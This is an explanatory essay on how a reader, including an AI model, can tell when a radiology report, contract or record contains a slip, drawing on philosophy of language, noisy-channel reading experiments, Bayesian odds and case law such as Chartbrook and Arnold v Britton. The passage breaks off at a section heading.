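# When an AI assistant should conclude that an authoritative document contains an error

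## What it means for a document to contain an error

AI assistants do much of their work from documents that somebody else wrote. A user uploads a scan report, a lease or a birth certificate and asks for a summary or a letter. People treat such documents as authoritative, meaning they act on them without checking the contents, often because they have no way to check. Authoritative documents still contain errors. When a passage looks wrong, the assistant has to judge whether it is wrong and what the writer intended, then decide whether to use the text, ask about it, warn the user or correct it. Courts, editors and pharmacists faced versions of this problem long before computers existed.

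Suppose a radiology report on an abdominal scan has a findings section, where the radiologist describes the images, and an impression, a short conclusion that may be the only part a busy doctor looks at. The findings twice describe a mass in the left kidney, but the impression reads "right kidney". A user gives the report to an assistant and asks for a referral letter to a surgeon, and the letter has to say which kidney has the mass.

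A similar case occurred in Minnesota in 2008. In January, a urologist at Methodist Hospital noted a mass on a patient's left kidney. The patient needed heart surgery first, which delayed the cancer operation by two months. The urologist examined him again on February 29, but the clinic was overbooked and the beeper kept going off, so he dictated his notes hours later, after seeing two other patients with right-sided kidney problems. According to the state investigation, as reported by the Star Tribune, he "inadvertently substituted the word 'right' for 'left'". On March 11, the surgeons removed the healthy kidney without looking at the radiologist's written statement, which was available to them. The next day, a pathologist found no cancer in the kidney, as the hospital's chief medical officer explained in MPR News' *Doctors removes cancer patient's one healthy kidney by mistake* (2008).

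*Even good hospitals make mystifying mistakes* (MinnPost, 2008), written by a physician that same month, lists ways the wrong side could have got into the chart, since the writer did not yet know the cause. The radiologist may have misspoken, a transcriptionist may have mistyped a correct dictation, or one of the treating doctors may have written down the wrong side. Any of these would have left the same wrong word in the chart.

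### What the words mean and what the author meant

The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory on the distinction, blurred in ordinary speech, between what words mean and what a person means by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the first as the general meaning a sentence has even when nobody is using it, and the second as the meaning one speaker gives it on one occasion. On this view, speaker's meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends.

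Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, roughly defined a person as meaning something by an utterance if they intend it to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. A radiologist who dictates "mass in the left kidney" wants the referring doctor to believe that there is a mass there, and to believe it because the doctor sees that the radiologist is telling her so. For a written document, "author's meaning" is a handier name for what the writer intended the passage to convey, regardless of the words on the page.

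Grice distinguished two senses of "mean". In the natural sense, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the non-natural sense, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and it is not. A tumour's shadow on a scan has natural meaning, but the radiologist's sentence about it has non-natural meaning, so a report can be clear and sincere and still be false.

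Grice held that an audience assumes a speaker means what the words ordinarily convey unless it has good reason to conclude otherwise. Context can supply that reason. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes the words themselves are enough. Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, by the philosopher Donald Davidson, explains that the absurdity of the ordinary reading alerts the listener to a mistake, and the similar sound points to the word she wanted. A mistaken "right kidney" in a radiology report offers neither clue. The phrase makes sense and nearly everybody has a right kidney, so a reader notices the error only by comparing the report's impression with its findings.

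When a document contains one word where its author meant another, it is safer to give the written word its ordinary meaning and treat the author as having used it wrongly. Davidson argued that if the listener has adequate clues, Mrs Malaprop's words literally mean, on that occasion, what she intends them to mean. That may work for a conversation, but a report has many readers, and a clerk who copies only the impression onto an operating list has no clue that "right" stood for "left".

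### Five kinds of real or apparent error

A **slip** is an error in which the words depart from what the author meant. The Minnesota surgeon's "right" was a slip, by his own account. Grice describes a non-verbal slip in which a man plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but carries it to the post instead, then "comes to" with his hand raised and protests that he never intended to do this.

An error is a **mistaken belief** when the words match what the author meant, but what the author meant is false. In Grice's example, a bus conductor rings the signal he intends to ring, which means that the bus is full, but he is wrong about the bus being full.

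A **copying error** enters a document after the author has finished it, through transcription, scanning, conversion or pasting. The MinnPost physician imagined a transcriptionist making this kind of error.

In a **misreading**, the text is correct and the reader has misperceived or misunderstood it. Davidson, for example, admitted that he saw "malaprop" used as a common noun in a magazine piece, thought the writer should have written "malapropism", and then found that he was wrong.

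An **intended oddity** looks wrong but conveys what its author meant, and is correct or binding. Said, Jafaar and colleagues (2026), in *Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma in a 60-Year-Old Man*, described a patient in Iraq with pain on his left side. Ultrasound showed a mass that seemed to arise from the left kidney, and no right kidney in the usual place. A CT scan then found the right kidney on the left side, below the left kidney and fused to it, an anomaly present from birth that affects roughly one person in a thousand. The tumour filled most of the right kidney and had grown into the lower end of the left one. A correct report on this man places a right-kidney tumour on the left of the abdomen, which a reader too quick to fix apparent errors would wrongly change. The case also contains a mistaken belief, since whoever first placed the origin of the mass in the left kidney presumably meant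 to.

All five turn up outside medicine. The examples here are invented, apart from the displaced kidney.

| Kind | Medical report | Contract | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A radiologist dictates "right" and means "left" | A drafter types "Buyer" in the clause on the seller's duty to deliver | A secretary writes "motion rejected" under a count of nine for and two against |
| Mistaken belief | A radiologist takes a harmless cyst for a tumour | Both parties state a floor area that they took from a faulty survey | A son gives the registrar the wrong birthplace for his late father, and believes it |
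| Copying error | Speech-recognition software drops "no" from "no fracture" | A clause pasted from an earlier deal keeps the earlier buyer's name | Scanning software turns 1918 into 1978 |
| Misreading | A reader takes a summary of last year's scan for this year's findings | A reader misses the clause that defines "month" as 30 days | An American reads the British date 4/5/2026 as April 5 |
| Intended oddity | A tumour of the right kidney lies on the left side of the body | The rent is one peppercorn a year | The second-born twin has the earlier time of birth, because the clocks went back in between |

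A single passage can fit several rows. *RadCoT*, a paper on detecting errors in radiology reports, gives the example of a male patient's abdominal CT report that mentions a uterus. The radiologist may have left in a stock sentence by accident, or somebody may have pasted the paragraph from another patient's report. The sentence may also be true, because the patient is a transgender man or has a rare condition of sexual development.

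Researchers who count errors in radiology reports often classify them by what appears on the page, which does not establish the cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, class naming the wrong side as a "factual" error, along with typing mistakes. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* treats it as an error of interpretation, in which the radiologist confuses the sides. Each label probably suits some reports. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, a study of how senior doctors proofread trainees' draft reports, the words changed most often were "one", "none", "right" and "left". A correction alone does not show whether the trainee misspoke or made an error of judgement.

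### What can settle the doubt

The cause of an apparent error matters because it determines whom to ask or where to look. An author who wrote "right" by a slip will correct it when asked "Did you mean left?" An author who believes a false statement will sincerely confirm it, and so will an author who intended a statement that is strange but true. Asking the author can therefore expose a slip, but telling a false belief from a strange truth takes evidence from outside the document. For the patient in Iraq, that evidence was the CT scan. In Minnesota it would also have been the images. The MinnPost physician pointed out that a CT scan has a fixed right and left, and that a last-minute look would have shown the tumour in the supposedly healthy kidney. The hospital responded by requiring surgical teams to check the images before every such operation.

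An assistant can check for a copying error by consulting an earlier version of the document, such as the recorded dictation or the signed original. To catch its own misreading, it only needs to reread the page. It should do this before reporting an error, since wrongly telling a patient that the radiologist got the side wrong does real harm.

An author's confirmation also becomes less reliable with time. By the morning of March 11, the Minnesota surgeon was acting on his own note. If a nurse had asked him then whether he meant "right", he would quite likely have said yes, because by then he believed what he had mistakenly written. Grice noticed a related difficulty in a few very hard cases, where a speaker who is asked afterwards what he meant relies less on memory than on a decision about how to take the words.

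In the referral case, it is natural to suspect a slip in the impression. "Left" appears twice and "right" only once, which supports that suspicion, though how strongly depends on how such reports usually go wrong. Other explanations are plausible too. Transcription software may have changed a correct dictation, the assistant may have mixed up the descriptions of two scans, or the radiologist may even have got the findings wrong and the impression correct. An assistant with only the report cannot inspect the images or hear the dictation, but it can reread the page and ask.

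### Two sources of authority

Readers trust a radiology report, like a witness's testimony, because its author saw something they did not. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the factors for evaluating a witness, and a radiologist can fail at each. She can misjudge the image, confuse two patients by the time she dictates, or say the wrong word. The first two failures produce mistaken beliefs, while the third produces a slip. The report's authority depends on the radiologist's access to the facts. Better evidence overrides it, which is why the pathologist in Minnesota did not need to argue about the chart's wording.

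A contract, by contrast, has authority because its words create the facts they state. When two parties sign a lease, the lease sets the rent rather than describing one that already existed. The same notes use the term "verbal acts" for statements that themselves affect the parties' legal rights, and explain that no issue of truth arises if a statement matters only because somebody made it. Wills and court orders work the same way, and all of these are operative documents.

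An operative document such as a lease can contain an error, such as a mistyped figure. But a term is not an error merely because it is unwise. The UK Supreme Court applied this principle in *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants)* (2015), which concerned holiday chalets on 99-year leases. The landlord read 25 of the leases as setting a service charge of £90 in the first year, rising by a compound 10% every year after that. On that reading, the annual charge under a lease granted in 1980 was more than £2,500 in 2015 and will exceed £550,000 by 2072. The tenants argued for a different reading, but the court rejected it by four to one.

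The majority held that a clause's imprudence is no reason to depart from its natural meaning. The bargain also looked less unreasonable when the parties made it, because inflation had run above 10% for a number of years in the 1970s and 1980s, and both landlord and tenant were gambling on its future rate. This does not explain four of the leases, whose tenants had agreed around 2000, when inflation was near 3%, to switch from a rise every three years to a rise every year. The court called this extraordinary but still enforced it. Even Lord Carnwath, who dissented, did not argue that a bad bargain is void. He found the clause ambiguous because it also mentioned a "proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses, and he thought that only the clearest words could justify such an improbable result.

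An assistant that summarised one of these leases and quietly changed "every year" to "every three years" would misstate what the tenant owes, though it could reasonably point out that the figure is startling. With a report, a number that seems impossible is much better evidence of an error than it is with a lease, because a report describes facts that exist independently of it. *RadCoT* lists a case in which the size of a kidney mass was recorded in metres instead of millimetres. A kidney mass cannot be four metres wide, even if a radiologist has signed the report.

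A false statement can also pass from a report into a document that people act on. Medical Protection's *Case report* describes a child with a poorly working right kidney whom a hospital had listed for removal of the left one. A junior doctor obtained consent based on the notes. The parents apparently queried the side, but the operation went ahead on the left. The referral letter can pass on an error in the same way. If the assistant writes "right kidney" in it, the surgeon's office receives a consistent letter, with no findings section to contradict it.

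### Terms for measuring error detection

How readily an assistant should suspect an error in a document depends partly on the **base rate**, the share of such documents, or of passages in them, that contain one. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two senior radiologists reviewed 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, and confirmed at least one error in 4.6% of them. The reviewers read the text without the images, so the figure leaves out most errors that came from mistaken beliefs. For example, they would not have caught a report that consistently placed a left-sided tumour on the right.

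A flag tells the user that a passage may be wrong and leaves the original unchanged. **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and **specificity** is the share of error-free texts that it doesn't flag. Qwen3, the Alibaba language model that Wang and colleagues tested on all these reports, scored 0.99 on both. Its **positive predictive value**, the share of flags that mark a real error, was lower, at 0.90, because error-free reports far outnumber those with errors. Among 1,000 such reports, about 46 contain an error and 954 do not. The model catches nearly all of the 46 and wrongly flags about five of the 954, so roughly one flag in ten is false. If errors were a tenth as common, the model would still raise about five false flags, but only four or five correct ones, so a flag would have about an even chance of marking a real error.

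**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. An assistant is well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the claims it calls 90% likely are true. If it tells users it is 90% sure which kidney a radiologist meant, but is right in only six such cases out of ten, users may rely on its answer when they should call the radiologist.

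## How a reader infers that the author meant something else

To judge how likely it is that the radiologist meant "left", an assistant has to weigh how likely she was to mean "left" or "right" in the first place, and how likely each meaning was to result in the words on the page. Psychologists who study reading call this the noisy-channel model, after the engineer Claude Shannon's 1948 work on garbled signals. The channel is everything between the writer's intention and the reader's understanding, including slips, bad typing and the reader's lapses of attention.

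### The noisy-channel model

Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, lay out the steps. The reader considers what the writer might have intended, with the literal meaning as one candidate among several. Each candidate has a prior probability, which is how likely the writer was to intend it before the reader takes the wording into account. Each also has a probability of turning into this particular text, with or without a slip. The reader multiplies the two and settles on the candidate with the largest product:

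P(message | text) ∝ P(message) × P(text | message)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The products don't have to add up to one, but the ratio of any two gives the odds between those two candidates.

The standard example is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Taken literally, a candle receives a daughter. The alternative is that the daughter received the candle and the writer left out "to". Suppose, with invented figures, that people intend the second message 100,000 times as often as the first, and that they drop the "to" once in 1,000 times. The odds are then 100 to 1 that a word is missing. But if they dropped it only once in ten million times, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of the literal meaning. A strange literal meaning is therefore never enough by itself to infer an error, because the reader also needs a believable way for a sensible message to have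 become this text.

Both probabilities depend on who is writing. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) includes this in the formula, where the prior describes what a particular person tends to mean and the channel describes how that person tends to garble it. A radiologist who dictates between interruptions probably has a noisier channel than one who rereads every report.

### Experiments on readers

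Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational Integration of Noisy Evidence and Prior Semantic Expectations in Sentence Interpretation*, tested whether people read this way. They swapped the roles in ordinary sentences to make them implausible, then followed each with a yes-or-no question. After the candle sentence, they asked whether the daughter received anything. A "yes" meant the reader had mentally corrected the sentence instead of taking it literally. In the basic version of the experiment, each person read 10 implausible sentences among 70 plausible ones.

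Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, a lecture, gave the main figures.

| Implausible sentences | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Two word changes away from a sensible sentence ("The ball kicked the girl") | 93.4% |
| One word change away | 56.1% |
| One change away, where the writer would have dropped a word | 46.0% |
| One change away, where the writer would have added a word | 66.1% |
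| One change away, with errors in half of the filler sentences | 42.7% |
| One change away, with many more implausible sentences in the set | 72.6% |

Readers were far more likely to mentally correct a sentence when one small slip would explain it. They also more readily assumed that the writer had dropped a word than added one. This is reasonable because a writer can only drop a word from the intended sentence but could add any word in the language, so each particular addition is rare.

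People also repaired sentences more often after seeing errors in other sentences. They did so less often when the share of implausible sentences rose from one in eight to nearly one in three, as if they had learned that this writer meant strange things. An assistant can use the same two cues. Typing errors elsewhere in a contract make it more likely that an odd provision is a mistake too, while many odd but deliberate provisions make it more likely that the next one is intended.

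In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) had two speakers each record the same kinds of sentence with and without a foreign accent. American listeners repaired the accented versions more often, presumably because they expected more mistakes from a foreign speaker. They chose the sensible reading of accented sentences like "gave the candle the daughter" 64.2% of the time. The accent made no reliable difference to "The ball kicked the girl", which needs a bigger repair. A separate group who only wrote down what they heard made few errors, so mishearing does not explain the result. The pattern held when the researchers repeated all three experiments.

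The model also accounts for a stranger kind of sentence, such as "More students have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine to many people until they try to work out what it compares. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) found that people's judgements of such sentences matched the model's new predictions.

Readers do consider that a writer may have swapped two words, at least small grammatical ones. This is a further problem for the original account, in which Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi concluded that readers treat anything beyond one dropped or added word as too unlikely to consider. The evidence comes from German, which marks subject and object on the word for "the" (*der* or *den*) and allows the object to come first, though writers seldom put it there. Bader and Meng gave people sentences in which a lettuce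 waters a gardener. When the subject came first, readers mostly took the sentence literally. When the object came first, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower than for ordinary sentences. Apparently these readers suspected that the writer had swapped *der* and *den*, since reversing the swap gives both a sensible meaning and the more common word order. The basic formula still holds, but the list of likely slips has to come from knowledge of the slips people make in that language and that kind of text.

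In their last experiment, Bader and Meng warned 36 people that some sentences would be implausible. After each implausible sentence, they asked the usual question and then asked for a corrected version. For subject-first sentences, people mostly answered the question literally but then corrected the same sentence by swapping its nouns. Bader and Meng attribute this to different priors in the two tasks. Someone answering a question can suppose that the researcher wrote the odd sentence on purpose, but a request for a correction implies that the sentence is wrong. An instruction to "find the mistakes in this lease" similarly implies that the lease contains mistakes, though it may have none.

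Another possible explanation of the candle results is that some readers never notice the problem. In *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, Paape (2024) asked people both whether they understood a sentence and whether it was correct. He calls readers "inferencers" if they understand the sentence but mark it incorrect, since they have probably noticed the error and worked out the intended meaning. "Slackers" understand it and mark it correct, probably because they skimmed past the error. "Pedants" stick to the literal words. He found that these three ways of reading compete within the same person. A yes-or-no question about the daughter cannot distinguish inferencers from slackers, so the 2013 figures may well include both.

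The difference matters for an assistant because a reader who skims past an error cannot warn anybody about it. Language models also produce repaired readings. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which gave the sensible reading to 92% of the sentences with a missing "to" and to fewer of those with an added one, much as people do. This does not show that it noticed the errors. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models that had to do a second task while reading often denied that an implausible sentence had its implausible meaning. They did so much less when they only had to read. An assistant that is drafting a letter while it reads a report may be in a similar position.

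### The odds in the kidney case

In the referral case, the radiologist places the mass in the left kidney twice in the findings and in the right kidney once in the impression. Assume for now that there is only one mass, that both sides were equally likely beforehand, and that she gets the side wrong once in every 500 times she names it. The rate is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

If she meant "left" throughout, she wrote two correct words and made one slip. The probability of that is 499/500 × 499/500 × 1/500. If she meant "right" throughout, she made two slips and wrote one correct word, which has a probability of 1/500 × 1/500 × 499/500. The first figure is 499 times the second, so the odds are 499 to 1 that the impression is wrong.

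That calculation assumes the three words are independent, so a slip in one does not make a slip in another more likely. But if she copied the second finding from the first, it repeats the first, right or wrong. That leaves only two independent words, one for each side, and either could be the slip. The odds therefore fall to even, whether she errs once in 500 times or once in 50,000.

Usually a reader doesn't know whether the author copied, and even a small suspicion greatly lowers the odds. If there is a one in ten chance that she copied the second finding, the odds are about 10 to 1 instead of 499 to 1. With a one in two chance, they are about 2 to 1. Identical phrasing in the two findings is a good reason to suspect copying. People tend to neglect whether sources are independent. In a set of psychology experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion from one original source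 repeated by others as in one from several independent sources, even right after agreeing that independent sources deserve more belief.

Another possibility is that the patient has a mass in each kidney. The radiologist might have described the left one in the findings and forgotten the right one, then mentioned only the right one in the impression, perhaps because it worried her more. Each word would then name the side she meant. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of patients with a kidney mass have one on each side, and that one report in 100 on such patients has these omissions. Even with three independent words, the odds that "right" is a slip drop from 499 to 1 to about 5 to 1. An assistant that considered only "left" and "right" would be far too confident, and its letter could leave out a tumour.

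These odds also apply only to what the radiologist meant. If she had another patient's scan on the screen, she could have meant "left" every time and still been wrong.

### Which evidence counts for most

On this model, a feature of a text is good evidence of a slip if it is common in texts that misstate their author's meaning and rare in texts that don't. This gives a rough ranking of kinds of evidence, though a strong example of a weak kind can outweigh a weak example of a strong kind.

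The first sign to look for is a contradiction within the document. If two passages in a medical report describe the same mass at the same time but disagree about which side it is on, at least one of them is wrong, and a reader can tell this without medical knowledge. The main risk is wrongly assuming that both passages refer to the same thing. They may describe two masses or two scans. Similarly, a contract may define a word for one clause and use it in its ordinary sense in another.

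Numbers that don't add up are nearly as good evidence, since they contradict each other. If the items on an invoice don't add up to the total, something is wrong or missing, such as a discount that may be on another page. The size of the gap can also be a clue. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a bookkeeper who finds a gap divisible by nine can look for a swap.

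The reader next considers whether the slip could have happened in a known way. The 4 and 5 keys are next to each other, "hypertension" sounds like "hypotension" in dictation, and a pasted clause can include the name of a buyer from an earlier deal. Such an explanation makes a suspected slip easier to believe, but it is poor grounds for suspecting one, because any "left" in a report could be a slip for "right" and nearly all of them are correct.

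Other records rank fourth because comparing them with the document can go wrong in many ways. An earlier letter may concern a different date or even a different patient, or its author may have copied the facts from the suspect document. In the Minnesota case, the surgeons relied on the urologist's note, which was wrong. But records closer to the facts, such as the scan itself or the signed original of a contract, outrank everything else here.

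Implausibility is the weakest ground for calling a statement an error when nothing contradicts the statement and no likely slip would explain it. An assistant trained on a great deal of ordinary text may nevertheless be more inclined to rely on this ground than on any other.

### When a statement is merely surprising

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for doubting surprising reports in his essay on miracles. He held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. When somebody told him that a dead man had been restored to life, he would weigh the chance that the witness was lying or had been deceived against the chance that it happened, and "always reject the greater miracle".

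Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, applies Hume's rule to events that are merely improbable, and sometimes it works well. For example, a genetic condition might affect one person in a million, and a test for it might be right 99.9% of the time. If a billion people took the test, about 999 of the thousand with the condition would test positive, along with nearly a million without it, so only one positive result in 1,002 would be correct. Most people are inclined to ignore the rarity of the condition and trust the test, and Hume's rule prevents this mistake.

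Hume's opponent Richard Price objected that improbability does not make a witness less able to report the truth. If a witness is wrong one time in ten, Price argued, whatever he reports is nine-tenths probable, however unlikely it was beforehand. This is false for the genetic test but true in an example from Millican. A newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and the clerk gets the number wrong 1% of the time. A reader holding ticket 718 sees 718 printed as the winner. The chance of a mistake, 1%, is ten times the chance of that ticket winning, 0.1%, so by Hume's rule the reader should disbelieve the paper. Yet the report is 99% likely to be true, because a clerk who makes a mistake could write any of 999 wrong numbers and would hardly ever write 718.

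Millican therefore revises the rule to weigh the improbability of an event against the probability of a false report of that very event. The probability of such a report is tiny for the lottery but comparatively high for the genetic test, because a wrong result for a healthy person can only be positive.

Documents contain both kinds of surprise. Only about one person in 1,461 is born on February 29, but an assistant that questioned every such birthday would nearly always be wrong, because a typing error could have produced many other dates. The word "right" is more like the genetic test, because someone who gets the side wrong can only write the opposite one.

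Added detail can make an improbable claim much more believable, as the Iraqi patient's displaced kidney illustrates. The anomaly occurs in about one person in a thousand. If a report stated only that a mass on the left side arose from the right kidney, a slip would be the better guess, because writing the wrong side, at the invented rate of 1 in 500, is more common than the anomaly. If the radiologist also wrote that there is no kidney in the usual place on the right, and that the right kidney lies below the left one and is fused to it, no ordinary slip would account for the report.

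A more general objection to doubting experts in this way is that they often write something down because it is surprising. A radiologist may not mention kidneys that are in the normal place, but she will mention one that isn't. The prior in the model is the probability that this author would intend this message, which can be far higher than the frequency of the event in the general population. Specialists also see more unusual cases than other doctors, because other doctors refer those cases to them. A reader who judges a specialist's report by what is normal in the population will suspect too many errors.

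Authors often show that they know a statement looks odd by using a word like "surprisingly" or noting that they repeated the measurement. Language models may not make full use of context like this. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) reports that, without context, every model tested rated plausible sentences as more likely than implausible ones. The models were less consistent in rating an implausible sentence as more likely after a context that made it plausible, and the results varied with the model and the kind of context.

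The objection applies to claims that are rare but possible, but it has little force when a report describes a kidney mass four metres wide, because no radiologist would knowingly report that.

### The harder reading

When two manuscripts of an ancient text differ, editors tend to prefer the harder reading, meaning the odder or more difficult wording. Copying is the noisy channel here, and copyists were more likely to replace a strange word with a familiar one than to do the reverse. Erasmus, who edited the New Testament in the early 1500s, thought that a reader who was not very learned or not very attentive would take offence at an apparent absurdity and change the text.

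Doctors prescribe the arthritis drug methotrexate once a week, which is unusual for a tablet. If one copy of a medication list has "weekly" and another has "daily", a clerk may well have changed "weekly" because it looked like a mistake, and a patient who takes the drug daily could die. Autocorrect can change an unusual surname in the same way. An assistant that prefers the more natural of two versions may therefore be choosing a copyist's change over what the author wrote.

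Editors set the rule aside when a simple copying error, such as a skipped line, would explain why a reading is difficult. The classicist Martin West warned that a difficult reading must still be plausible in itself. The rule also applies only when there are at least two versions and some reason to think that one descends from the other or that both have a common ancestor. It doesn't help with the kidney report, where there is one version and neither "left" nor "right" is the harder word.

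### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing what was meant

A reader can be sure that a passage contains an error without knowing what the author intended. Gibson's lecture describes an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 24 people as they read sentences beginning "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing" and ending in "anecdote", "antidote" or "hearse". Both "antidote" and "hearse" are wrong, but only "antidote" resembles the intended word. "Antidote" produced a late electrical response called the P600, as grammatical mistakes do, while "hearse" produced only an earlier response, the N400. Gibson and his collaborators propose that the P600 occurs when the reader can correct an error rather than only notice it.

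Readers often know that a document contains an error without knowing what the author meant. Suppose an invoice lists items of £320, £450 and £180, and a total of £905. The items add up to £950, so something is wrong. The difference of 45 is a multiple of nine, which suggests that two digits were swapped. The clerk may have typed 905 for 950 in the total, or the second item may really be £405, in which case the total is correct. Each explanation needs exactly one swap, so a reader can't tell from the invoice alone which is right. The four-metre mass has the same problem, since a tumour could measure four millimetres or four centimetres. Courts correct a contract by interpretation only when both the mistake and the correction are clear.

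A reader can sometimes recover the author's meaning without recovering the exact words. When Bader and Meng asked people to correct the object-first sentences, 48% of the corrections swapped the articles and 38% swapped the nouns. The two corrections differ in word order, but in both of them the gardener waters the lettuce. That is enough for somebody who only needs to know who watered what, but somebody preparing an exact transcript still needs to know which wording the author intended.

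The kidney report is harder to correct. If the radiologist copied the second finding from the first, the assistant can be nearly certain that something is wrong. Either "left" or "right" is a slip, or there are two masses and each section of the report omits one. But the assistant still can't tell which side is correct, and if there is only one mass, left and right are equally likely.

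## How courts decide that a contract contains a drafting mistake

English courts will correct the words of a contract only if it is clear both that they contain a mistake and what the parties meant instead. If an invoice's total is out by £45 and there are two equally simple explanations, the mistake is clear but the right correction is not. The leading statement of the rule is in *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

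Chartbrook owned a building site in London. Persimmon, a housebuilder, agreed to build flats on it, sell them and pay Chartbrook for the land. Persimmon guaranteed Chartbrook a minimum for each flat, which came to £53,438 for a 700-square-foot flat. It also promised an "Additional Residential Payment", defined in the contract as 23.4% of the price of each flat "in excess of" that minimum, with an allowance for selling costs.

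Chartbrook subtracted the minimum from the sale price and claimed 23.4% of the remainder. Persimmon argued that it owed only the amount by which 23.4% of the whole sale price exceeded the minimum. If a flat sold for £250,000 with no selling costs, Chartbrook's method would give about £46,000 and Persimmon's about £5,000. For the whole development, the figures were £4,484,862 and £897,051.

Chartbrook's reading fitted the grammar better, and the trial judge and two of the three Court of Appeal judges accepted it, but the House of Lords found for Persimmon. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, pointed out that a guaranteed minimum implies a larger payment that may or may not fall due. On Chartbrook's reading, the extra payment was due on any such flat that sold for more than £53,438, although both sides expected prices around £200,000. Chartbrook replied that the housing market might have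 collapsed. Lord Hoffmann could not believe that anyone guarding against a collapse would choose so exact a figure instead of, say, £50,000. The figure made sense as the land's share of a flat's value, which there was little reason to subtract from the price of the whole flat.

He stressed that courts do not easily accept that people have made linguistic mistakes in formal documents. In the noisy-channel model, they assume that slips are rare. But once a case passes both parts of the test, the court may rearrange the words as much as it needs to. He also admitted that judges will sometimes disagree, because a reading that one finds tolerable will seem absurd to another.

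The court asks what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood them to mean. This is slightly different from asking what the author meant. A contract has at least two authors, and here they may have meant different things. Chartbrook's two principals testified that they had always understood the payment the way they now claimed, and the trial judge believed them. But one of them had calculated on his copy of an offer letter that a flat would have to sell for more than £228,000 before any extra payment was due. That threshold exists only under Persimmon's reading, and he could not explain why he had calculated it.

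### Rectification and reformation

Persimmon could not use the offer letter to interpret the contract, because English courts do not interpret a contract by looking at the negotiations that led to it. Positions shift until the parties sign, so an earlier letter is often a poor guide to the final bargain. Going through all the correspondence is also expensive, and someone who later buys the contract, or lends money against it, has never seen the letters. Lord Hoffmann conceded that this rule sometimes holds people to terms that a reasonable observer of the negotiations would not think they had intended, but he accepted this for the sake of economy and predictability.

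A party who needs to rely on letters from the negotiations can ask for rectification, in which the court changes the document to record what the parties had agreed. The party has to show that both sides shared an intention on the point, expressed it outwardly, and still held it when they signed, and that the document failed to reflect it by mistake.

English judges have disagreed about whose view of the common intention counts. Lord Hoffmann thought a reasonable observer's view counted, though he did not need to decide this because Persimmon had already won. CMS's *Court of Appeal lays down new test for rectification of contracts* explains that the Court of Appeal departed from his view in 2019. According to Latham & Watkins' *English Court of Appeal Confirms Proper Test for Common Mistake Rectification*, a reasonable observer's view now counts only if the document was supposed to carry out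 an earlier concluded contract. Otherwise the parties must actually have shared the intention, and the law firm Wiggin adds that they must have understood from their communications that they shared it. Unless the accepted offer letter counted as a contract, Persimmon would probably have failed this test, because the judge had found that Chartbrook's principals honestly believed something else.

Davies, in *Rectification versus Interpretation*, quotes Lord Neuberger, a former president of the Supreme Court, on how the two routes differ in practice. A document corrected by interpretation has always had the corrected meaning, whereas a judge asked to rectify it can refuse, or impose conditions, because the claimant delayed or an outsider relied on the words. Davies wants courts to leave more mistakes to rectification, which exists for that purpose, and to stay closer to the parties' chosen language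 when they interpret. Australia's highest court already takes a similar approach, and does not let background evidence contradict words that have a plain meaning.

The US counterpart of rectification is called reformation. Butt, Kissane and colleagues (2026), in *Court Reforms Advertising Lease to Correct Scrivener's Error*, describe a New York decision from April 2026. An advertising company had the right to advertise on the windows of 35 Wall Street. Its 2017 agreement allowed the "Lessee", meaning the advertising company, to terminate if the commercial space behind the windows was let or sold. The building's side argued that the word should have been "Lessor", and the company replied that "Lessee" was deliberate.

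The court changed the word. It required "clear, positive, and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil disputes. The same parties had made similar agreements in 2013 and 2014, and both gave the right to the landlord. That evidence is good but not conclusive, since the parties could have renegotiated the term by changing one word. The court also relied on the commercial context, presumably because a landlord with a new tenant needs the windows back, while an advertiser gains little from a right to leave at that moment. The agreement also had a renewal clause that did not set the rent or length of a renewal. The court held that clause unenforceable and did not supply the missing terms.

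Sahota (2025), in *Court Reforms Guaranty To Correct Clerical Error and Save Lender Millions*, describes another New York case, in which a lender pasted a clause from a loan agreement into a guaranty, a separate promise by somebody else to cover the debt. The clause still made the "Borrower" liable, when it should have named the guarantor. Read literally, it made the borrower guarantee its own debt. That guarantee was worthless to the lender, because the borrower owned only a shopping mall that the lender already had a mortgage on. The trial judge found the clause ambiguous and refused to change it. In 2024, an appeal court changed it, partly because other clauses in the guaranty set out the guarantor's liabilities.

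### The solar farm rent

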